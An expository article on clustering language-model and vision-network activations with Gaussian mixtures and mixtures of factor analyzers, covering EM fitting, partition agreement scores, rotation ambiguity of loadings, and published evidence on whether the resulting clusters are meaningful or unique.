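# Gaussian mixture clustering of neural network activations, and the problem of many equally good partitions

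## What a Gaussian mixture does with a set of activations

Gaussian mixture clustering of activations is a technique from interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that studies what trained neural networks compute and how. A network turns every input into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect many of these lists, fit a statistical model made of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and treat each cloud as a group of inputs that the network handles alike. If the groups are real, they show what the network distinguishes. For example, one cluster might contain the names of months and another closing brackets in code. But one dataset usually supports many models that describe it about equally well and group it differently. A claim about a cluster is therefore only as strong as the argument for preferring that grouping, or for thinking that the other groupings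 contain the same cluster.

### Activations, and what researchers cluster

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input position. In a language model, each position is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, researchers usually collect activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything, and it makes more sense to study the whole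 vector as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Those points do not seem to fill the space evenly. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that activations bunch together by meaning and vary along only a few directions within each bunch. The hope is that a dense region marks a feature, a property of the input that the network represents and uses. But bunching alone does not show that the network uses the property. Points can lie close together simply because the text repeats itself, even if no later layer depends on what they share.

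Studies that cluster a network's activations differ in what each point represents. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) grouped the token activations in each layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, into 1,000 clusters, which people then labelled. *Cluster Paths* (2025) used one point per image and 20 clusters for each block of a vision transformer. Its clusters included ones that a language model named "natural perches" and "cloudy backgrounds".

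Other researchers cluster the neurons themselves. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) looks for sets of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to neurons outside the set. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) groups neurons by similarity of function. It found that measures of similarity based on "upstream" information consistently gave different modules from measures based on "downstream" information, even in the same network. Both kinds of measure are sensible, so the clusters can depend on which one a researcher chooses.

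A third possibility needs the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is also the standard alternative to clustering. An SAE rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and the coefficient $f_i(x)$ is a linear function of $x$ with negative values set to zero. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million directions on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any token. An SAE represents an activation as a sum of features, so one token can be French, sarcastic and about a bridge at once, whereas a mixture assigns the activation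 to a region. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) clusters the dictionary directions of an SAE for the model Gemma-2-9B, because directions that write into similar parts of the residual stream may jointly encode one variable.

From here on, each point is the activation at one token, and a cluster is a set of places in text that a person can read.

### From a density to a partition

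A Gaussian mixture is a probability density over the space of activations, built as a weighted sum of $K$ Gaussian densities:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Each Gaussian, called a component, has a mean $\mu_k$ that sets its center, a covariance $\Sigma_k$ that sets how far it spreads in each direction, and a weight $\pi_k$ that gives the share of the data it accounts for. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. In 1,000 dimensions, a single unrestricted covariance has 500,500 free parameters, so researchers working on language models use mixtures of factor analyzers, where each covariance is the sum of a low-rank matrix and a diagonal noise matrix.

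The textbook chapter *Mixture Models and EM* reads the formula as a two-stage recipe. To produce a point, first pick a component with probability $\pi_k$, then draw from that component's Gaussian. The data show the point but not the pick, and clustering means inferring the pick. (Nobody need believe that a language model produces activations this way; the recipe is a device for getting at groups.) Bayes' theorem gives the probability that component $k$ produced a given $x$, which statisticians call the responsibility of $k$ for $x$:

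$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

For example, a one-dimensional mixture might have two equally weighted components with unit variance and means 0 and 3. At the point $x = 1$, the first component's density is proportional to $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$ and the second's to $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. The equal weights and the shared constant cancel, so the first component's responsibility is $0.607 / (0.607 + 0.135) \approx 0.82$, and the second's is 0.18.

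Assigning each activation to its most probable component turns these soft assignments into a partition. In the example, the border falls at 1.5, halfway between the means. This step discards information, since a point at 1.4, where the first component's responsibility is only 0.57, gets the same label as a point at −1, where it is 0.999. The border also depends on the weights. If they change from one half each to 0.1 and 0.9, the first component's responsibility for $x = 1$ drops to about 0.33 and the point changes group, though neither Gaussian has moved.

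Such borderline values are often rare with real activations, because differences in log-density add up over many dimensions and push responsibilities towards 0 or 1. These extreme values can mislead, because a responsibility of 0.999 is a probability that assumes the fitted mixture is right. A second fit may assign the same activation, with equally high probability, to a group with quite different members.

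A Gaussian mixture also assigns every activation to a cluster. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, instead compress residual-stream activations to 50 dimensions and run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and leaves the points between them unassigned. Across their models and layers, the median share of tokens assigned to a cluster was about 45%.

### Fitting the mixture

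Fitting means choosing the weights, means and covariances that give the data the highest likelihood, usually reported as the average of $\log p(x_i)$ over the $n$ activations. No formula gives the best parameters directly, because they depend on each component's responsibility for each point, and the responsibilities depend on the parameters. Expectation-maximisation (EM) therefore alternates between computing the responsibilities and updating the parameters. *Revisiting k-means* (Kulis and Jordan, 2011) gives the updates in full.

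In the expectation step, the algorithm holds the parameters fixed and computes the responsibility $r_{ik}$ of every component $k$ for every activation $x_i$. In the maximisation step, it holds the responsibilities fixed and re-estimates each component as if it owned a fraction $r_{ik}$ of each point. With $n_k = \sum_i r_{ik}$ as the component's effective number of points,

$$\pi_k = \frac{n_k}{n}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i r_{ik}\, x_i, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i r_{ik}\,(x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^{\top}$$

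Suppose the data are the five numbers −1, 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the starting guess is the two-component mixture above. The expectation step assigns the first component nearly all of −1 and 0, 0.82 of the point at 1, and almost nothing of 3 and 4. Its new mean is about −0.05. The second component's new mean is about 3.27, below the 3.5 that 3 and 4 alone would give, because it also includes 0.18 of the point at 1. The weights become 0.56 and 0.44, and the cycle starts again.

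No cycle can lower the likelihood (Bishop, 2006, lecture slides). The procedure settles at a local maximum that can depend on the starting point.

The alternative to EM is gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh call EM the more popular choice for ordinary mixtures, but gradient descent works on small batches of data, and Shafran and colleagues use it for their language-model mixtures. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) recounts a 1996 result by Xu and Jordan that an EM update moves a component's mean by the gradient of the log-likelihood, multiplied by the component's covariance and divided by its total responsibility. Switching optimisers changes the steps taken and perhaps the local maximum reached, but not the likelihood function.

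K-means, the best-known clustering algorithm, is a limiting case. Give all components the same round covariance $\sigma^2 I$, hold it fixed, and let $\sigma^2$ shrink towards zero. In the example, the first component's responsibility for $x = 1$ is 0.82 at variance 1 and 0.998 at variance 0.25, and it tends to 1 as the variance vanishes. Kulis and Jordan show that this happens in general: all the responsibility goes to the nearest mean, so the expectation step becomes "assign each point to the closest centre" and the maximisation step becomes "move each centre to the average of its points". On the five numbers above, k-means would put the centres at 0 and 3.5 and stop. What it minimises is the total squared distance from points to their centres:

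$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_k \lVert x_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

Unlike a mixture, k-means has no weights or shapes for its clusters, so it may cut a long thin cloud into several pieces where a mixture could cover it with one stretched component. But k-means takes little compute, and practitioners often run it first to supply a mixture's starting means. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) uses the same nearest-centre rule, assigning each token activation to the closest entry in a learned codebook after an encoder has transformed it.

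### Scoring the agreement between two partitions

The numbering of components is arbitrary, so cluster 7 in one fit may be cluster 212 in another fit to the same activations. A score of agreement between the two partitions therefore has to ignore the labels, which is usually done by comparing pairs of points. The Rand index is the fraction of pairs that both partitions put together or both keep apart.

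That fraction is flattering when there are many clusters. Two unrelated random partitions into 1,000 equal groups agree on about 99.8% of pairs, since nearly every pair is apart in both. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) removes the agreement that chance would produce. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of points in group $i$ of the first partition and group $j$ of the second, with $a_i$ and $b_j$ the sizes of those groups. Then

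$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

where $S = \sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}$ counts the pairs that are together in both partitions, $A = \sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}$ and $B = \sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}$ count the pairs together in each one, and $E$ is the value of $S$ to expect from random partitions with the same group sizes. Identical partitions score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and a negative score means less agreement than chance.

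For example, one fit might group six activations as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another as {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The first fit puts $A = 6$ pairs together, the second puts $B = 7$ pairs together, and $S = 4$ pairs are together in both. There are 15 pairs in all, so $E = (6 \times 7)/15 = 2.8$. The ARI is $(4 - 2.8)/(6.5 - 2.8) \approx 0.32$, while the unadjusted Rand index is 0.67. The fits differ only in where they place activation 3, but this is a large disagreement in a set of six.

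### Fit, meaning and uniqueness

Statisticians have long distinguished two uses of mixtures, estimating a density and finding groups. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, treat these as separate aims that can call for different numbers of components. They illustrate the ambiguity with a standard set of enzyme measurements. A three-component fit has one large component with mean 0.19 and weight 0.61. A four-component fit splits it in two, with means 0.16 and 0.26 and weights 0.38 and 0.23, and the overall density hardly changes. Under a different prior on the weights, the fourth component is instead a tiny one that covers the largest observations, and the density is nearly identical to the three-component one. Any of the three fits would do for estimating the density, but whether the large group appears as one kind of thing or two depends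 on the fit.

A Gaussian mixture fitted to activations raises three questions. The first is whether the density fits, and the likelihood of held-out activations gives a fair answer. The second is whether each cluster is interpretable. To judge this, a person or a language model reads the text behind the cluster's members and looks for a common theme. The third is whether another partition would have done as well. Neither a good likelihood nor a readable cluster can settle this, because each describes only one fit. For example, a reader who sees a coherent cluster of sea animals from one fit can't tell from it that another fit, with the same likelihood, sorted the animals by size.

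## Fitting mixtures to language model activations

An unrestricted Gaussian mixture has too many parameters to fit to a language model's activations at the scale researchers want. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so a single covariance matrix has 2,304 × 2,305 / 2 free entries, or about 2.66 million. The largest mixtures of Shafran and colleagues have 32,000 components. With unrestricted covariances, a mixture of that size would have about 85 billion parameters, more than thirty times as many as Gemma-2-2B.

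There would also be too little data to estimate full covariances. Shafran and colleagues train each mixture on 100 million activations, an average of 3,125 per component. An estimated covariance has nonzero variance in every direction only if the component has more points than there are dimensions. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger open model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions, so the average component would have too few points. Its estimated variance would be zero in some directions, and a Gaussian with zero variance in any direction has no finite density.

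A diagonal covariance needs only 2,304 numbers, but a component of this kind can stretch only along the coordinate axes. Since a rotation of the residual stream would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, real clusters have no reason to line up with those axes. *Large-scale gradient-based training of Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (2023) presents the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) as a way to move smoothly between the diagonal and the full case. Each component gets a small number of directions, called loadings, along which it can stretch freely. For Gemma-2-2B, the counts compare as follows:

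| Covariance of each component | Numbers per component, with its mean | 32,000 components |
|---|---|---|
| One variance for all directions | 2,305 | 74 million |
| Diagonal | 4,608 | 147 million |
| Ten loadings, with noise common to all components | 25,344 | 0.8 billion |
| Full | 2,657,664 | 85 billion |

### The mixture of factor analyzers

Factor analysis is an old statistical method that explains the correlations among many measured variables by a few unobserved factors. An MFA, which Ghahramani and Hinton described in 1996, gives every component of a mixture its own factor analysis. Its recipe for producing an activation $x$ starts like that of an ordinary mixture, with the choice of a component $k$. Then draw $R$ factors $z$ from a standard Gaussian, draw some noise $\epsilon$, and add everything up:

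$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi)$$

The columns of the matrix $W_k$ are the $R$ loadings. The noise covariance $\Psi$ is diagonal, so the noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in the others, and any correlation between coordinates has to come from the loadings. The covariance of component $k$ is

$$C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$$

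Shafran and colleagues use a version in which all components share a single $\Psi$. Components can therefore differ in weight, position and the directions along which they stretch, but not in noise.

Two dimensions and one loading are enough to see how this works. Let a component have mean $(3, 1)$, loading $(1, 2)$ and noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. Its covariance is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

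which is a cloud stretched along the direction $(1, 2)$. To compute the density at a point, the algorithm needs the inverse and the determinant of $C$. For a full covariance in 2,304 dimensions these are expensive, but the low-rank form allows a shortcut. The determinant of $C$ equals the determinant of $\Psi$ times that of the small matrix $I + W^\top \Psi^{-1} W$, which has only $R$ rows. In the example that gives $1 \times (1 + 5) = 6$, the same as $2 \times 5 - 2 \times 2$. A similar identity gives the inverse, so with ten loadings training never has to invert anything larger than a 10 × 10 matrix.

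The responsibilities and the partition then follow as in any Gaussian mixture. The MFA adds a second piece of information, the activation's position inside its component. Its best estimate of the factors is

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1}\, W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k)$$

For the point $x = (5, 3)$, the difference from the mean is $(2, 2)$ and the formula gives $\hat z = 6/6 = 1$. The point therefore splits into the centroid $(3, 1)$, a local offset of 1 × $(1, 2)$, and a remainder of $(1, 0)$ that the model treats as noise. (Ordinary least squares would give 1.2 rather than 1. The estimate is smaller because the recipe draws factors near zero more often than large ones.)

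With real activations, the centroid identifies the region a token falls in, and ten coordinates give its position within that region. If several components have sizeable responsibilities, Shafran and colleagues add up their centroids and offsets, weighted by responsibility. The model amounts to a dictionary of $K(1 + R)$ vectors, or 352,000 for the largest fits, of which a typical activation uses eleven. Unlike the vectors in an SAE's dictionary, most of these have only local meaning. A large value on one component's third loading is unrelated to a large value on another's.

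### From k-means to a fitted mixture

Shafran and colleagues run k-means on a random sample of 4 million activations and use its centres as the initial means. They give all components equal initial weight, draw the initial loadings from a standard Gaussian, and set the initial noise covariance to the identity matrix. This initialization led to a better likelihood than the two random ones they also tried.

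From there, gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood adjusts the means, loadings, noise and weights together, one batch of activations at a time. Batches are useful because 100 million Gemma activations take up about 920 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and standard EM would go through all of them before each update. A gradient step could, however, produce weights that no longer sum to one or a matrix that is not a valid covariance. *Model-based Clustering using Automatic Differentiation* (Kasa and Rajan, 2020) handles the weights by optimising unrestricted numbers $\alpha_k$ and setting $\pi_k = e^{\alpha_k} / \sum_j e^{\alpha_j}$. The form $WW^\top + \Psi$ is a valid covariance as long as the noise variances stay positive.

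Initialising with k-means probably affects the result, since k-means favours round clusters of similar width. For the largest mixtures, the 4 million sampled activations provide only 125 per initial centre, so a different sample could easily shift many of the centres.

### The loadings fix a subspace, not a set of axes

One kind of multiplicity follows from the algebra alone. Take any rotation matrix $Q$ with $R$ rows, and replace the loadings $W$ by $WQ$. Because $QQ^\top = I$,

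$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = W Q Q^\top W^\top = W W^\top$$

Rotating a component's loadings doesn't change its covariance, so the likelihood, the responsibilities and the partition stay the same too. For example, suppose a component in three dimensions has the loadings $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives roughly $(1.41, 0.71, 0)$ and $(-1.41, 0.71, 0)$. Both pairs add a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. But if the first original loading separated comedies from thrillers and the second separated films from television, each new loading would mix the two distinctions.

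The data determine only the subspace that the loadings span and how much the activations vary in each direction within it. Kasa and Rajan note that singling out one set of loadings takes another $R(R-1)/2$ constraints, which is 45 for ten loadings. Training supplies none of these constraints. The likelihood is the same for every rotation of the loadings, so the resulting axes depend on the random initialization. An analyst can choose axes by convention afterwards, for instance by taking the direction of greatest variance in $WW^\top$ as the first axis and the direction of next greatest variance at right angles to it as the second. This makes the axes repeatable, at least when no two variances are equal, but it gives no reason to think that the network uses them.

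This ambiguity has little effect on clustering, because rotating a component's factors changes neither which component each activation belongs to nor the distances between the estimated factors. Claims about which tokens lie close together inside a component therefore hold under every rotation. Interpreting a component's third loading, however, requires a convention for choosing the rotation.

### What the regions contain

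Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs on activations for text from The Pile, a large public collection. They used two layers from each model, about one third and two thirds of the way through (layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B), and fitted mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components to each layer. They gave every component ten loadings, as a compromise between capturing local variation and keeping training manageable. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) have since fitted MFAs with between 1 and 16 loadings per component to four language models.

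The loadings improve reconstruction. On 10 million activations from Wikipedia, k-means with the same number of centres had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the MFA, so activations vary in an orderly way around their centroids. With 32,000 components, the MFA also had lower error than publicly available SAEs at two of the four layers, with 4.48 against 4.60 at Gemma's layer 18 and 0.004 against 0.023 at Llama's layer 8. The SAEs did better at the other two layers, although Shafran and colleagues write that they reconstruct better in all settings. They add that the MFA reconstructs an activation poorly if it is unlike anything in the training text, because no component fits it well.

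To find out what the regions contain, Shafran and colleagues sampled components from every fit and had the language model GPT-5-mini read 25 contexts with high likelihood under each. It labelled some regions narrow, meaning they hold one word or lexical pattern, such as "in" in various contexts, and others broad, meaning they cover a theme, such as films or emotions. One narrow region in Gemma holds the word "developing". Shifting activations along one of this region's loadings made the model more likely to produce names of diseases. A second loading favoured words for countries, and a third favoured terms from drug research. The loadings seem to separate some of the word's uses.

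In Gemma, adding components increases the share of narrow regions, while Llama's regions remain mostly broad even with 32,000 components. Shafran and colleagues infer that Gemma's activations group mainly by token and Llama's more by meaning, and they suggest that differences in normalisation and attention may contribute. Their data can't separate these causes because they come from two models that differ in many ways, including size.

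The number of components also changes what the loadings capture. GPT-5-mini labelled the loadings as semantic or syntactic after reading the 12 contexts with the highest coordinate on a loading and, separately, the 12 with the lowest. In all the fits, narrow regions lean towards syntactic variation, such as letter case or punctuation, and broad regions towards semantic variation. Narrow regions become more common as the number of components grows, but so do semantic loadings, probably because once a component holds a single word, mostly the context varies.

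The region labels are more reliable than the loading labels. Three people who sorted 29 regions into broad and narrow agreed on every one, and GPT-5-mini agreed with them. On a sample of 58 loadings, Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) averaged 0.29 between people and 0.44 between GPT-5-mini and people. The rotation problem applies here as well, because an equally good set of loadings could have received other labels. The overall shares are more reliable than any single label because they average over the axes that random starts picked in many components.

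Both kinds of label are based on contexts with high likelihood, which come from a region's dense core. Two fits could place the same core in a component and give it the same label, yet assign thousands of activations near the border differently, so matching labels don't show that the partition is unique. The twelve fits also cover twelve different settings, so they show how regions change with the model, the layer and the number of components, but not how much they would change if the same training ran again from another random seed.

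### Neighbouring regions that share a theme

Several components often share a theme. Shafran and colleagues took 670 components from their fits with 8,000 components, found the three nearest neighbours of each by the distance between centroids, and asked GPT-5-mini how many of the three shared the component's theme. At least one neighbour shared the theme for 61% of the components, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. In Llama, for instance, separate components for happiness and surprise belong to a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

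39% of the components shared a theme with none of their three nearest neighbours, and the average component shared one with about 1.2 of them. Shafran and colleagues don't report the rate for randomly paired components, which would show how much of this overlap is due to the components being close together. The random rate is probably low, because the 8,000 components cover many subjects and GPT-5-mini was told to count only clear matches. Shafran and colleagues conclude that a concept may correspond to several neighbouring Gaussians rather than a single one.

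If they are right, the individual component is a less natural unit than it looks. A mixture with 1,000 components might cover all emotions with one Gaussian, while two mixtures with 8,000 components might each use five but divide the emotions differently. The neighbourhood as a whole could be much the same in all three mixtures.

### Earlier clusterings, and a network without clusters

Shafran and colleagues believe they are the first to apply MFAs to language models, but researchers had fitted Gaussian mixtures to the activations of image networks years earlier. In *Analyzing Learned Convnet Features with Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture Models*, Malmgren-Hansen, Nielsen and Engholm (2017) clustered the activations of VGGNet, a convolutional network trained on photographs of everyday objects, while it processed microscope images of gland tissue. A Dirichlet process prior leaves the number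 of components open, and its concentration parameter sets how readily the fit adds new ones. They capped the number at 50. In the early layers they treated the activations at each image position as one data point, so they could colour the image by cluster. The clusters covered larger areas in deeper layers, and by layer 10 those outside the background roughly marked the positions of cells, although the network had not been trained to find them.

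In layer 14, each of the 165 images was one point. With the concentration at 0.1, the fit produced two large clusters and five tiny ones. One large cluster was 74.4% benign tissue and the other was 92.9% malignant. With the concentration at 0.2, the first became a cluster of 27 images, all benign, but the second dropped to 64% malignant. The network and images were the same, so the concentration alone determined which diagnosis had the purer cluster. Malmgren-Hansen and colleagues could see this trade-off only because the images were labeled with diagnoses, and language model activations have no such labels.

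A second line of work avoids mixtures. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, used HDBSCAN instead of k-means because nobody knows in advance how many concepts a layer holds. Each point was an image, which they described in most experiments by the average activation of each unit in a layer. The first layer of a network that reads handwritten digits had separate groups for 1s that lean left, lean right and stand straight. A late layer of an image classifier had a group of images of people holding fish, and the training photographs of one fish species mostly showed people holding their catch. In an informal test, eight machine learning practitioners gave the groups similar names.

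Bäuerle and colleagues also found that the groups depend on the data. More images generally gave more and finer groups, and a group of night scenes appeared in a training set but not in the matching test set. They argue that this is not a problem for a tool meant for exploration, and they are right, because the fish pattern was worth finding even if many other groupings exist. But this dependence on the data would matter to anyone who wanted to count the concepts in a layer.

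In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) repeated the method and examined the points that HDBSCAN leaves unclustered. With the recommended settings, it left out 73–95% of the images given to a standard classifier, which Bäuerle and colleagues had not reported. Language models do somewhat better by this measure. Specht and colleagues could cluster about 65% of tokens in early layers and about 40% in later ones, though the median score for how well the clusters separate was only 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. Specht and colleagues also compressed the activations before clustering, a step that Tuononen and colleagues tried and dropped because its effects were too erratic.

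Their main subject was DeepRx, a neural network that recovers transmitted bits from a radio signal. Between 59% and 97% of the samples stayed outside every cluster, and the share grew as they added data. When they tuned the settings to leave out as few samples as possible, nearly all the samples fell into one large cluster, and the scores for cluster quality were close to zero. A two-dimensional map of the activations showed why, with the samples forming a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. This makes engineering sense, since conventional receivers also adjust gradually to noise instead of switching methods at set thresholds.

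A clustering can still be useful without having found separate concepts. The original method assigned 15.6% of the samples from an unfamiliar type of radio channel to clusters. A revised version assigned only two of them to clusters, so it could be used to detect unusual input.

HDBSCAN could at least return a result that looked like a failure. A Gaussian mixture with eight components, fitted to the same band of activations, would divide it into eight pieces. Each piece would cover a limited range of signal quality, so a reader could give it a sensible name, such as "moderate noise". But the names would fit just as well if the borders between the pieces moved a long way along the band.

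## Evidence that the clusters mean something

Researchers have used two kinds of test to try to show that clusters of activations are more than convenient divisions of the data. In the first, a person, a language model or a simple classifier tries to recognise what a cluster's members have in common. In the second, researchers use a cluster to change an activation and check whether the network's output changes as the cluster's label predicts. The second kind gives better evidence that the network uses what the cluster captures. Both kinds need a comparison with groupings that should fail the test, but few of the published tests include one.

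### Readable parts and readable clusters

Shafran and colleagues measured how much of an activation each method describes in readable terms. They took 50 activations per method from The Pile and broke them into parts. An MFA gives two parts, the centroid and the local offset, while an SAE gives one part for every active direction. The interpretability fraction is the share of the parts' total length that belongs to readable parts:

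$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $v_i$ is a part and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of parts that the annotators marked as interpretable. For example, if a centroid has length 8, its offset has length 2, and only the centroid is interpretable, the fraction is 0.8. The fraction averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs.

The labelling procedures differed, however. For each SAE direction, a language model read an existing description from the website Neuronpedia and judged whether it related to the token's context. For the MFA's local offset, graduate students looked at the 10 members of the component with the most similar factor coordinates (the near group) and the 10 with the least similar (the far group). They marked the offset as interpretable if the token shared a concept with the near group that was absent, or much weaker,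 in the far group. This test avoids the rotation problem, but it is much easier to pass than the SAE test. The students could look for any shared concept in examples chosen around the token itself, while the language model had to use one fixed description, which may have been poor.

The fraction also leaves out whatever the parts fail to reconstruct. A method could score 1 with a readable centroid and nothing else, even if the centroid were far from the activation. The result does support the modest claim that an MFA gives a short, usually understandable description of a token. The size of the gap between 0.96 and 0.29 is harder to interpret.

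A 2026 experiment applied the same test to k-means clusters and SAE features. It used about 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. K-means divided a sample of one million into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two, five times over, to give 2,048. In each of 500 trials per setting, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash received two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and a decoy with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini identified the real cluster about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With features from an SAE of 65,536 directions, its accuracy was about 79%.

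The experiment's author points out that the comparison is confounded because the snippets were always the 20 best examples available. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so the judge saw the top 0.01%. An SAE feature had about 39 candidates, so the judge saw roughly half of them, including many weak activations. Even with 2,048 clusters, 20 snippets would be about 0.4% of the candidates. A fair comparison would take snippets from the same percentile for both methods, or at random from all the members. Random sampling would also test activations near the clusters' borders.

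Accuracy was already close to its ceiling with 64 clusters and improved only slightly with 2,048, so the test can't show which level of the tree divides the activations best. Some splits also didn't look sensible, such as the division of the verb cluster, which left "is", "was", "are" and "be" in both halves. Each half could still look coherent in the test, because the decoy is a random mixture of snippets from across the activation space, not from the neighbouring cluster.

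### What reconstruction error can show

If activations really do bunch together, replacing each one with a point in its cluster should lose little. The mean squared errors of Shafran and colleagues on Wikipedia text were as follows:

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 components | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | K-means, 32,000 centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
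| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

On Gemma's layer 18, the MFA and the SAE have similar errors, and the MFA needs 32,000 components to beat the SAE. On Llama's layer 8, the MFA beats the SAE by much more, but so does plain k-means, whose error with only 1,000 centres was 0.007, less than a third of the SAE's. A method that replaces each activation with one of 1,000 fixed vectors should not normally beat a large SAE, so this SAE probably reconstructs the layer unusually badly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for Gaussian regions in particular.

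K-means has also served as a baseline for SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. With roughly 4,000 or 16,000 centres, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance of the activations at two layers. This percentage is the reduction in total squared error from replacing each activation with its nearest centre instead of the overall mean. Basic SAEs did about as well while using many directions per token, and better ones often exceeded 90%. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that activations are sums of sparse features, because a method that uses one vector per token can score nearly as well.

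High explained variance doesn't show that there are clusters, either. A rough run of the same code on random data, unchecked by its author, explained 70–85% of the variance. Whether that figure is possible depends on how the variance is spread across dimensions. If it were equal in all 512 dimensions of the activations, information theory would limit 16,384 centres to explaining about 4% of it. If a few directions hold most of the variance, the same number of centres can explain far more, even for a single smooth cloud. A useful baseline would therefore be data drawn from one Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, and only the variance explained beyond that baseline would be evidence of clustering.

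### Detecting named concepts with fixed exemplars

Another way to test a partition is to check it against concepts that somebody else has named. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with an algorithm that records an average for each region but doesn't use it to decide which activations belong there. Instead, each region is anchored to an exemplar, a real activation that stays fixed from the moment the region appears. The algorithm, a version of leader clustering from the 1970s, has four steps:

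1. Take a sample of activations, compute their mean, and measure the distances between pairs. Set the threshold at a chosen percentile of those distances. A lower percentile gives smaller and more numerous regions.
2. Go through the activations in a stream. Subtract the mean from each one and scale it to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. Compare it with the exemplars so far. If the nearest is within the threshold, the activation joins that region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region.
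4. Stop when a whole batch, typically 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar.

A new activation then belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar. The method does not maximise a likelihood, and nobody has to choose the number of regions. Rumbelow estimates that it needs about a thousandth as many tokens as a comparable SAE.

Suppose the threshold is 30 degrees and activations arrive at angles of 10, 35, 50 and 20 degrees. The first becomes an exemplar, and the second joins its region. The third is 40 degrees from the first, so it starts a new region, and the fourth joins the first region. If the activation at 35 degrees had come first, the other three would all have joined it, giving one region instead of two. The partition depends on the order in which activations arrive, though some regions reappear more reliably than others.

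The test used AxBench, a benchmark with 500 named concepts, on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. Rumbelow built the regions from The Pile without concept labels, then used labelled examples to choose one region for each concept. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so chance is 0.5. The average was 0.889 with 226 regions, 0.937 with 5,796 and 0.930 with 18,674. Choosing the best of 16,384 SAE features for each concept gave 0.911.

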